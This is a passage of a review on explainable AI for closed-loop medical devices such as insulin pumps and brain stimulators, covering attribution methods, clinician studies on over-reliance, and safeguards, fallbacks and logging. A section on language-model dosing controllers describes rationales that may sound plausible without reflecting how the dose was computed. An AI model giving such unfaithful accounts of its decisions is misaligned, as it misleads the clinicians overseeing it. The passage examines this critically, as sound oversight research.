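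Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about testing. A user wants to decide between two possible behaviours near the patient, such as a dose that falls with glucose and one that rises. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second, each taken for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses the attribution alone,

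specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Random guessing can do as well. The theorem assumes that the model could behave one way on inputs similar to the patient's and another way on other inputs, as neural networks of moderate size can.

That result is a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks that were not designed to confuse their users, training ten on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images. As a remedy, the paper suggests running the model many times with different inputs, which requires the kind of access that Babic and colleagues favour.

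In the 30 November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues extend these doubts to more explanation methods and identify when the methods can be informative. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases more than the output alone does. If the model may be arbitrarily complex, gradients, counterfactuals, SHAP and anchors (rules that mark out a region where most cases get the same output) are all uninformative. They become informative if the user knows that the model is simple in some respect, for instance that a tree has few levels or that slopes change slowly.

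Suppose the network that recommended 1.9 units at a glucose of 220 has a gradient there of 0.02 units per mg/dL, and the developer guarantees that the gradient never changes by more than 0.0005 for each mg/dL of glucose. With the other inputs fixed, a straight-line estimate gives 1.9 − 0.8 = 1.1 units at 180. The guarantee limits the error to ½ × 0.0005 × 40² = 0.4 units, so the dose must be between 0.7 and 1.5. Without the guarantee, the gradient at 220 would not rule out any dose at 180. But a network under such a limit is already partway to the constrained models that Rudin recommends.

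The philosophers Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that critics ask too much of explanations, which can be useful without replicating the model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and scientists learn from idealised models that they know to be false. They also cite a study in which post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's outputs would respond to changed inputs. The comparison with science is fair up to a point. A physicist who ignores friction generally knows when friction matters, whereas a clinician reading a SHAP plot rarely knows where it stops being accurate. A guarantee like the one above would give the clinician some of that knowledge.

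### Changing an input is not changing the patient

Even a completely faithful attribution would describe the model, not the patient's body. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the difference with simulated patients, whose true causes of disease they could set. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to predict kidney disease from smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescriptions. It worked fairly well, giving a random patient with the disease a higher risk than a random patient without it 80 percent of the time.

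SHAP ranked insulin prescriptions as the most important input to a model that predicted kidney disease in a simulation, although insulin had no effect on the kidneys there. Diabetes caused both the kidney disease and the prescriptions, and the model had no input for diabetes, so it used the prescriptions as a sign of diabetes. The ranking correctly reflected the model's reliance on prescriptions. But a patient who stopped taking insulin to reduce the predicted risk would get a better score without any benefit to the kidneys, and would probably become seriously ill.

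Age had the wrong sign for a different reason. It raised the risk of kidney disease in the simulated population, but older people also end up in hospital for many other reasons. Greater age was therefore associated with lower risk among hospital patients, and the model learned this pattern. Smoking caused hypertension, which caused kidney disease, but smoking ranked last because the model already had hypertension as an input.

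Carriero and colleagues stress that readable models have the same limitation. Entering a lower figure for active insulin into the correction rule raises the recommended dose, but it does not change how much insulin is in the body. An explanation of a model trained on past records cannot show what happens to patients when treatment changes. That takes a trial or an analysis with explicit assumptions about causes.

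### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their outputs in ordinary sentences, which patients find much easier to read than a list of each input's share of the result. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, used them to build an insulin controller. A neural network learned to dose simulated patients by trial and error, with a heavy penalty for dangerously low glucose. Sarkar then converted its inputs and doses into text and trained two open language models to reproduce the doses. These models write a rationale beside each dose. For a stable glucose of 220 with 0.8 units of insulin active, the dose was 0.75 units, and the rationale was that a larger dose might build up on top of the insulin still working.

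In simulation, the better controller kept adults in the target range 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.1 percent for the network used to train it. Its rate of catastrophic failures (glucose below 40 or above 600) was also lower, at 1.60 percent compared with 2.79 percent. Simulated conventional treatment had a rate of only 0.35 percent, though it had the advantage of meal announcements.

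The title's claim to interpretability depends on the rationales. Across 100 scenarios, human evaluators judged more than 90 percent of the rationales to be consistent with the sensor data and with good diabetes care. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this measures plausibility. The controllers learned to copy doses from a network that produced no rationales, and Sarkar attributes the rationales to the controllers' language ability from before this training. Nothing in the procedure ensures that a rationale reflects the calculation behind the dose. A separate program checks for contradictions, such as a large dose beside the words "glucose is falling rapidly", but it would not detect a sensible rationale that was unrelated to the calculation.

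A simple first check would be to change the active insulin from 0.8 units to zero, leave the other inputs alone and see whether the dose rises. If it stayed at 0.75 units, the rationale would be false. Sarkar reports no such test, but insists that an explanation is not evidence of safety and passes every dose through fixed limits before the pump can deliver it.

Plausible text from language models has misled researchers before. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* cites experiments by Atanasova and colleagues in which coherent explanations misrepresented how a model had decided. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers can be part of how it reaches the answer, but it may still be unreliable, because training could change what the model writes without changing what it does.

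For example, developers might reward a dosing model for rationales that endocrinologists like. The rationales would become more convincing, but the doses might be no better.

### How often researchers use these methods

Two reviews from 2026 report very different rates of explanation methods, and much of the difference comes from what each review included and counted. Schopp and colleagues found explicit explanation methods in 14 of 161 studies of closed-loop neurotechnology, or 9 percent. Souei and colleagues found explainability methods in 66.1 percent of 239 studies of deep brain stimulation.

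| | Schopp and colleagues | Souei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readable models | Left out simple, threshold-based and purely statistical algorithms; a readable model alone did not count | Counted as explainability, in 72 studies |
| Rankings of which inputs matter | 8 studies | 94 studies |
| SHAP and other specialised methods | 6 studies, about 4 percent | About 13 studies, or 5 percent |
| All explainability methods | 14 studies, 9 percent | About 158 studies, 66 percent |

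Some studies in the second review used more than one method, so its rows add up to more than the total. The two reviews' figures are nearly the same on the narrowest count.

Definitions alone do not explain why the two reviews' counts of rankings differ. The reviews also cover different fields. Souei and colleagues included research on choosing patients for surgery and predicting their outcomes, where a ranking of risk factors is a natural result to publish. Schopp and colleagues included 71 studies of brain-computer interfaces, many of which used neural networks to decode brain signals. Souei and colleagues may also have used a looser standard for what counts as a ranking.

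Neither figure shows that clinicians can see why a device acted. In the deep brain stimulation review, seven of the eight studies that used SHAP predicted patients' outcomes. Several of the 14 neurotechnology studies were also about prediction, such as predicting complications after surgery from age and body mass index. Souei and colleagues add that a ranking normally describes a model's average behaviour rather than explaining an individual decision. They also say that SHAP plots appear in publications but not in the software clinicians use.

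### Explaining on a small battery

Running these methods inside an implant would be difficult. For a model with n inputs, each input's Shapley value is an average over 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of the other inputs, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains. With 20 inputs and 100 reference patients, an exact explanation of one output could take about 100 million runs of the model. SHAP software therefore approximates the values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, the original approximations assume that the inputs are independent, which is rarely true of measurements from one body.

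An insulin pump has a few minutes between readings, but an adaptive brain stimulator can change its current within a quarter of a second, so an explanation that took longer could not help anyone stop the change. Memory is also limited, and the implant would have to store the reference patients alongside the model. Power may be the tightest limit, because explanations would use the same battery as treatment. Schopp and colleagues found studies in which more sophisticated seizure detectors drained the battery faster, and others that reduced the number of sensors or recording channels to save energy.

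Engineers can move heavy processing outside the body. Four of the studies in Schopp and colleagues' review proposed cloud computing for this, and Sarkar suggests that a compressed model could set insulin doses while explanations run separately on a phone. This saves power, but the explanation would come from a model that had not computed the dose. A safer design would have the device save its inputs, its output and the version of its model, so that an outside computer could rerun exactly the same model later. Investigators could use the resulting explanation, but it would come too late for anyone who wanted to intervene. An implant that uses a linear rule avoids most of this trouble because it calculates each input's contribution as part of calculating the score.

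## Do explanations help clinicians reject harmful advice?

An explanation that misdescribes the model could still protect patients if it helped clinicians notice bad recommendations. Explanations improve oversight if clinicians who see them reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice. The second condition is needed because a clinician who rejected all advice would never follow a wrong recommendation.

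Overall accuracy can improve even when explanations make a physician worse at catching harmful advice. Suppose software recommends doses for 100 patients, and 90 of the doses are right. Without explanations, the physician accepts 70 of the right doses and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. With explanations, the physician finds the software more convincing and accepts 80 right doses and 7 wrong ones. If the physician replaces every rejected right dose with a wrong one and every rejected wrong dose with a right one, the number of patients who get the right dose rises from 75 to 83, even though the physician accepts two more harmful recommendations.

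Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which 240 lay people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations improved people's accuracy by making them follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

### Insulin doses on a hospital ward

Few experiments have tested explanations on dosing decisions. In one, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the dose that a neural network recommended, and finally saw an explanation as well, with at least a week between steps. The study measured error as the average distance from the dose chosen by a panel of three specialists.

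| | Alone | With the AI dose | With the AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians did significantly better with explanations than when working alone, while the AI dose by itself brought no significant improvement. He and colleagues suggest that explanations may therefore be indispensable in some settings. But comparing the last two steps isolates the effect of the explanations, and that difference was not significant. Everyone also went through the steps in the same order and was seeing each patient for the third time by the last step, so practice could account for some of the gain.

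Only the four junior clinicians became significantly more accurate with explanations. The four seniors also became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed, so their added confidence seems unlikely to help patients.

In ten cases, the researchers replaced the real explanations with faulty ones by shuffling which input went with which contribution to the dose. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians, which suggests that clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, and losing confidence is a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation. Because the doses still came from the same network, the experiment shows how clinicians respond to ordinary advice with a faulty explanation, but not whether a good explanation would help them recognize a bad dose.

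The real explanations came from a relative of SHAP that also scores pairs of inputs. Three specialists reviewed its output, and engineers added constraints to the method to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. For one patient, doctors had cut the lunchtime insulin from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch had risen from 211 to 267 mg/dL. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason to give less insulin, while the constrained one counted it as a reason to give more. The specialists judged 52.5 percent of the items in the original explanations fully correct, and 74.3 percent of those in the final ones.

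The constraints made the explanations more plausible but did not change the network. If the network really lowered that patient's dose because glucose rose, the original explanation was faithful and the constrained one hid a dangerous fault.

### Two drugs in intensive care

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors treat the collapse with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can kill, and doctors who see the same patient often choose quite different doses.

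In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluids and vasopressors for 16 patients on a computer. They had no help with some patients, and for others they saw other doctors' doses, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation that ranked the inputs behind it. The recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what unaided doctors prescribed, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted them by 85. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation.

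The experiment measured how much advice influenced doctors, but it could not measure whether they resisted bad advice, because there is no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, so questionnaires may not show how explanations affect decisions. Several doctors commented that the inputs ranked as important made no physiological sense.

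The same group later tested deliberately dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each treated six simulated patients in a mock intensive care room, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose their doses, saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could then change the doses. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

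The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. (The paper's abstract gives 92 percent for unsafe advice, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion.) They could clearly tell the two apart, but with a system that seldom makes dangerous mistakes, most of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about 8 of those and 287 of the safe ones at the same rates. Some of the safe ones may have warranted stopping, given how much doctors disagree about sepsis.

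Every doctor saw explanations, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the explanations helped. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues provide a hint in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, which recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

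With only 19 doctors, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. The explanations for each patient were also identical whether the dose was safe or not, so studying them would have done little to help a doctor tell the two apart. The doctors probably caught the errors because the doses were absurd. One recommendation was to increase vasopressors steeply in a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A dose double the correct amount might have been much harder to catch.

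Doctors who reject a recommendation can still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

A doctor who first chooses 4 units, sees a recommendation of 8 and settles on 5 has moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation, so the influence is 0.25. On this measure, unsafe advice did not influence doctors significantly less than safe advice. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe recommendations were much further from their own doses. The doctors who moved most tended to ask for senior help, which would protect patients only if a senior doctor was available.

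Counts of accepted and rejected advice don't capture this kind of influence. In a think-aloud study of 24 intensive care clinicians, described in HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs*, some clinicians ignored the AI's advice and others relied on it, considered it or negotiated with it.

### When the explanation gives the fault away

The clearest test of whether explanations expose bad advice is a diagnostic study that Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half saw only the AI's ratings,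 while the other half also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the AI had used.

Some of the models were biased on purpose. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Anyone who understood the explanations could therefore tell that the model was faulty.

The Hospitalist reports the results separately for each kind of model. Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI, and the table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with it.

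| | AI rating only | AI rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased ratings alone, without explanations, lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Clinicians who also saw heatmaps lost slightly less, but they were still far less accurate than they had been without any AI. Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice that the model was using the wrong part of the image and to stop relying on it, and was surprised that they did not.

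Clinicians can recognize a heatmap over the bones as evidence of a fault only if they know that a heatmap shows what the model relied on, and stop to ask why a lung disease would show up in bone. The study was an online survey, and its participants were younger than clinicians in general. Clinicians who work with one system for months might get better at reading its heatmaps.

### How strong is the pull of wrong advice?

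Explanations have to overcome clinicians' strong tendency to follow advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

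| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists got no explanations, so these figures show the size of the problem but not whether explanations would reduce it. The researchers supplied the suggestions, and no patient's care depended on the answers. As Sánchez points out, clinical systems do not normally make mistakes in 12 of 40 cases. Over-reliance may not be milder in practice, though, because people who rarely see a system fail have less reason to check it.

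Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

A system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small and contained an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests a general limit of explanations. Most systems explain the alerts they give, so clinicians get no explanation to help them when the system misses something.

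### Why do the studies disagree?

Reviews differ on how often explanations help. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations of the AI's advice. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports benefits in 38 of 53 studies.

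Much of the difference comes from what the reviewers counted. Strong and colleagues included displays of the AI's confidence as well as explanations, and counted better interpretability as a benefit alongside better diagnoses. They also found that the format mattered in 22 of the 53 studies, with some formats adding to mental workload or leading to over-reliance. Jackson and colleagues left out studies with fewer than 30 decision-makers, which would exclude the insulin study of eight clinicians.

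Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations made clinicians perform worse when the AI was wrong, including two of the five in which explanations improved performance overall. Clinicians in those two studies were in a similar position to the physician who accepted 80 right doses and 7 wrong ones. In two other studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing explanations of incorrect advice. A safeguard should have that effect, but lower trust doesn't prove that they rejected the advice.

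Some apparent benefits of explanations come from the AI's advice itself. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that people detected far more infections with explained AI advice than with a standard clinical scoring rule. But their sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 whether the advice came with the contribution of each input, similar past cases or just figures on the AI's general performance. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes a comparison that separates the two effects. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 percent to 87.7 percent. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further increase was not significant.

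Expertise probably accounts for part of the remaining disagreement. Less experienced clinicians have more to gain from good advice, as in the insulin study, but experts are better placed to recognise an explanation that makes no medical sense. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's recommendation was uncertain. An average over both groups, or over mostly correct advice, can easily hide such a pattern.

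How much time clinicians have also matters. The doctors in the sepsis simulation were under no time pressure and spent more than five minutes on each patient, while those in the earlier computer experiment spent about 80 seconds. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone but not when they had AI advice, because they relied on it. This reliance helps when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, clinicians in a hurry are the least likely to read an explanation closely enough to notice.

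The quality of the explanation also matters, as the shuffled insulin explanations suggest. Explaining the recommendation for a particular patient tends to help more than describing the model in general. However, clinicians may not demand high-quality explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. These clinicians were not greatly concerned when two methods gave conflicting explanations, provided the alert was accurate. All the alerts they saw were accurate, but clinicians at the bedside do not yet know whether an alert is accurate, and the explanation is supposed to help them judge.

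### Can the clinician check the claim?

Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on advice depends more on whether they can verify it than on whether it comes with an explanation. This would explain several results. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but a physician who reads that lactate contributed 0.3 to a vasopressor dose cannot check the 0.3. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis partly because a flagged spot is easy to inspect, but calls this a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

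A more direct study, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (May 2026), examined how people judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs when given 18 correct AI recommendations and 6 incorrect ones. It found evidence that explanations people could verify encouraged them to check the image. But each X-ray always came with the same recommendation, so the images with wrong advice may have been harder to read. The benefit may also be smaller for drug doses, where the evidence is spread across charts and blood tests instead of being in one image.

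Clinicians can check part of an insulin explanation in the same way. If it lists 0.8 units of active insulin and the pump's log shows 3 units, the clinician has found a serious error in the input. But the clinician cannot check how much the active insulin contributed to the dose without running the model again. Designers could therefore show the inputs, their sources and measurement times first, and give the contributions less prominence. No experiment here has tested that layout on dosing errors, but it would at least direct attention to information a busy clinician can confirm.

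More detail about an AI's advice can make people follow it more without helping them judge whether it is right. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate price estimates based on a car's photographs and its specifications. When the two estimates agreed, people followed the AI more, even though the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not make it more likely to be right. When the estimates conflicted, people's decisions did not change. A dosing system that displayed several agreeing components could reassure clinicians in the same way, although the components might all depend on one faulty sensor.

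### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have clinicians commit to a decision before the software shows its own. They can then compare the two and look again if they differ greatly. This is one of several cognitive forcing techniques, which make people think before they accept advice. Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort.

One drawback of having clinicians answer before they see an AI's advice is that they hold on to their first answers. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's answer. In the 1,384 cases where the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched only 139 times (10 percent). In the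 569 cases where the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer 487 times (86 percent).

The dermatologists therefore corrected 139 mistakes and made 82 new ones, a net gain of 57 right answers out of about 5,350. This matches the improvement of one percentage point that Küper and colleagues report. If the dermatologists had always followed the AI, they would have gained 815 right answers, or about 15 points. By being cautious, they avoided 487 errors but missed 1,245 corrections, so their caution was worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does more than about two and a half times as much harm as ignoring a right one.

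That could well be true for a drug that can kill in overdose, but it probably isn't for a skin cream. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much of the stubbornness came from answering first. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders directly, and clinicians did better when they saw the advice before making their own assessment. One would expect this with an AI that is usually right. A hospital could reasonably ask clinicians to choose a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation only for high-risk drugs, or only when the recommendation is far from the patient's previous dose.

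### Other remedies

Changing how software words its advice has produced conflicting results. In *Just Following AI Orders* (2022), clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their decisions were unbiased without advice, but when a biased algorithm told them what to do, both groups called the police more often in emergencies involving African Americans. This seems to favour software that gives clinicians information and lets them draw the conclusion.

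In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians in the United States six difficult decisions on which the AI performed badly. Physicians who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent for those who saw less prescriptive advice. The researchers think the plain recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. Always following the recommendations would have given 31.8 percent, so physicians did better than the advice, but this comparison doesn't show that the advice helped them.

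Sepsis specialists may find it easier to dispute a specific dose than a collection of relevant facts. People deciding whom to send to an emergency may have had less to dispute. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI information add rigorous insights that complement the clinician's own reasoning on complex cases.

Software can also display a level of certainty with its output. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, this improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI displayed high certainty, perhaps because they stopped checking. Such a display is useful only to the extent that the stated certainty matches the actual error rate.

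There is little evidence that training helps clinicians reject harmful advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without them. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating it.

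A second human opinion looks more promising. In the sepsis simulation, doctors asked for senior help in 40 percent of cases before seeing any advice and in 57 percent after seeing unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones (70 percent versus 28 percent). But colleagues can also make things worse. When the researcher playing the nurse argued for the unsafe recommendation, two junior doctors who had meant to stop it changed their minds.

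Explanations may reveal more faults before a system is deployed than afterwards, and Jabbour recommends searching for bias before deployment. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw only a few heatmaps, but a developer could review hundreds from the same model and notice that they repeatedly highlighted the bones of people over 80.

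## How are systems overseen that act without approval of each step?

People oversee closed-loop devices mainly by deciding in advance what the devices may do and by studying their records afterwards. An explanation cannot help anyone stop a device that acts before they can read the explanation. An insulin pump, for example, may give a wrong dose while its user is asleep.

Before switching on automatic control, a clinician can learn what the device measures, how it responds and how far it can adjust treatment. *Principles of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, by Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, adds that clinicians need to understand how a device behaves when something fails, as well as under ideal conditions. While the device is running, clinicians and patients mainly need to know whether it is still adjusting treatment or has switched to a fixed setting. The reasons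 for a particular dose matter more afterwards, when an investigator has time to study them.

### Limits, checks and fallbacks

A hard limit is a highest or lowest dose that the controller cannot override. Brain stimulators have two sets of limits. The manufacturer's limits keep the electrical charge below levels that could damage tissue, but a dose within them can still be painful or activate the wrong area. The clinician therefore looks for narrower limits that suit the patient, by raising the current after the operation and noting the levels at which symptoms ease and side effects begin.

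Limits can also withhold treatment that a patient needs. NeuroPace's epilepsy implant gives up to five bouts of stimulation for each event it detects, then no more until that detection has cleared and a new one begins. It also has an adjustable daily maximum of stimulation episodes. These limits protect the brain from overstimulation, but the implant does nothing more for a seizure that outlasts the fifth bout.

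A dose within the limits can still be wrong if the sensor is faulty, so devices also need what Marks and colleagues call trust checks, which test whether a measurement could be genuine. In a spinal cord stimulator, for example, a nerve response can't be smaller than zero. Theft detectors and induction cooktops can also disturb the stimulator's recording. When a check fails, the device should alert someone and usually switch to a fallback mode, a safe setting that doesn't depend on the suspect signal.

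The right fallback depends on the disease. A Parkinson's stimulator can return to constant stimulation, which is the established treatment. If electrical surgical tools interfere with the epilepsy implant, it suspends all treatment until a clinician reprograms it. A person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long, so a pump's fallback must still deliver some insulin.

Designers also have to decide when automatic control may resume. If one normal reading were enough, a loose connection could switch the controller on and off all night, so Marks and colleagues suggest requiring the checks to pass for a set period first. In an earlier article, they recommend that clinicians review the recorded signals from time to time, partly to avoid becoming complacent. But sending those signals out of an implant drains its battery.

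### A glucose sensor that reads too high

Suppose the patient whose correction factor is 50 is asleep with no correction insulin still active and a glucose of 120 mg/dL, which is the target. The sensor develops a fault and reads 70 too high. The pump receives a reading of 190 and applies the correction rule: (190 − 120)/50 = 1.4 units. That dose lowers the patient's glucose by 70, to 50, which is low enough to cause confusion. The sensor still reads 70 too high, so it shows 120.

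The controller has brought the sensor reading to its target but has driven the patient's actual level far below it. An alarm set to sound below 70 does not sound, because the reading never fell below 120. A neural network with the same sensor would have no better information.

How fast the error appears partly determines whether other safeguards stop the fault. The table compares a sudden jump with a drift over two hours. During the drift, the pump responds to each small rise with about 0.06 units of insulin. The limits are illustrative, and the calculations ignore the delay before insulin acts.

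| Safeguard | Reading jumps by 70 | Reading drifts up by 70 over two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reject readings outside 40 to 400 | Misses it | Misses it |
| Reject rises of more than 25 in five minutes | Stops it before any dose | Misses it, since each rise is about 3 |
| Allow at most 1 unit in a single dose | Delays the other 0.4 units by five minutes | Has no effect |
| Allow at most 1 unit of correction insulin in four hours | Glucose falls to 70 instead of 50 | Glucose falls to 70 instead of 50 |
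| Sound an alarm when the reading is below 70 | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| Alert the user when 0.8 units have not lowered the reading | Misses it, since the reading falls from 190 as expected | Catches it when glucose is about 80 |

The check on sudden rises therefore catches the jump, and the check on insulin's effect catches the drift. The second check cannot identify the cause, because a late snack or a blocked tube would produce the same pattern. The pump should stop giving corrections, switch to the clinician's preset background rate, and prompt the patient to do a finger-prick blood test, which doesn't rely on the sensor. If the test shows low glucose, the pump should pause the background insulin as well. Returning to the last good setting would be risky here, since nobody knows when the drift began.

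An error that built up over 15 minutes would pass both checks, because each reading would be about 23 higher than the last, just under the allowed rise, and the readings would later fall as expected. Only the four-hour limit would then protect the patient. That limit would also apply when a reading of 190 was correct, leaving glucose about 20 above target, which seems a minor drawback.

Developers can find gaps like this before anyone wears the pump by testing it on simulated patients, which are sets of equations for how glucose responds to insulin and food. They can repeat the fault at many sizes and speeds, and in simulated patients with different insulin sensitivities. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 100, but the pump's correction factor is still 50. With the 15-minute error, the four-hour limit would let this patient's glucose fall from 120 to 20, which could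 be fatal, so the limit has to be different for each patient.

Simulated patients respond only in ways that someone has written into the equations. Marks and colleagues give the example of a cough, which suddenly moves the spinal cord relative to a stimulator's electrodes. They advise designers to measure how fast this happens in a representative group of people, or to plan for the worst case if they lack the data.

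### What an investigator needs from the log

Suppose a relative finds the patient confused in the morning, and a finger-prick test shows a glucose of 50. An investigator with only the sensor readings and doses would see one modest correction followed by a perfect 120. The log would contain the sensor's error without any sign that it was an error. To reconstruct what happened, the investigator needs:

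- every sensor reading with its time, including any that the pump rejected, and the glucose estimate the controller used;
- the dose the controller computed, the dose after limits, and the amount the pump delivered;
- the patient's settings, the active insulin the controller assumed, and the version of the software;
- every failed check, alert and change of mode, and when anyone responded;
- meals, finger-prick results and other information from outside the sensor.

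The investigator can then rerun the same version of the controller. With a reading of 190, it computes 1.4 units, the same dose as in the log. With the true value of 120, it computes no correction. The software therefore calculated the dose as designed, and the fault lay in the sensor and in the checks that should have caught its error. If the controller had still computed 1.4 units at 120, the investigator would have to look for a fault in the controller itself.

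NeuroPace's system lets users change the detection settings on a computer and see how its brain implant would have classified stored events. The implant holds less than an hour of brain recordings, but it prioritizes critical recordings so that newer ones do not replace them, and patients can transfer data after an event.

Because a device has so little memory, its designers have to choose what it keeps. The earlier article by Marks and colleagues recommends logging every change in the system's state and any unexpected or unsafe change in the body. A slow sensor drift might not trigger either kind of entry, so a pump should also keep ordinary readings, which take up far less space than brain recordings.

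### Which safeguards require insight into the model?

The limits and checks in the sensor example would work the same way for the correction rule and for a neural network. Whoever sets them needs to understand the patient and the sensor, but not the model. Other kinds of oversight require some knowledge of the model.

| Task | What someone has to understand |
|---|---|
| Setting dose limits | How much the patient can tolerate |
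| Checking the sensor | How the sensor fails and how fast the body can change |
| Choosing a fallback | Which treatment is safe without the signal |
| Rerunning a logged decision | Nothing about the model's workings, if an exact copy is available |
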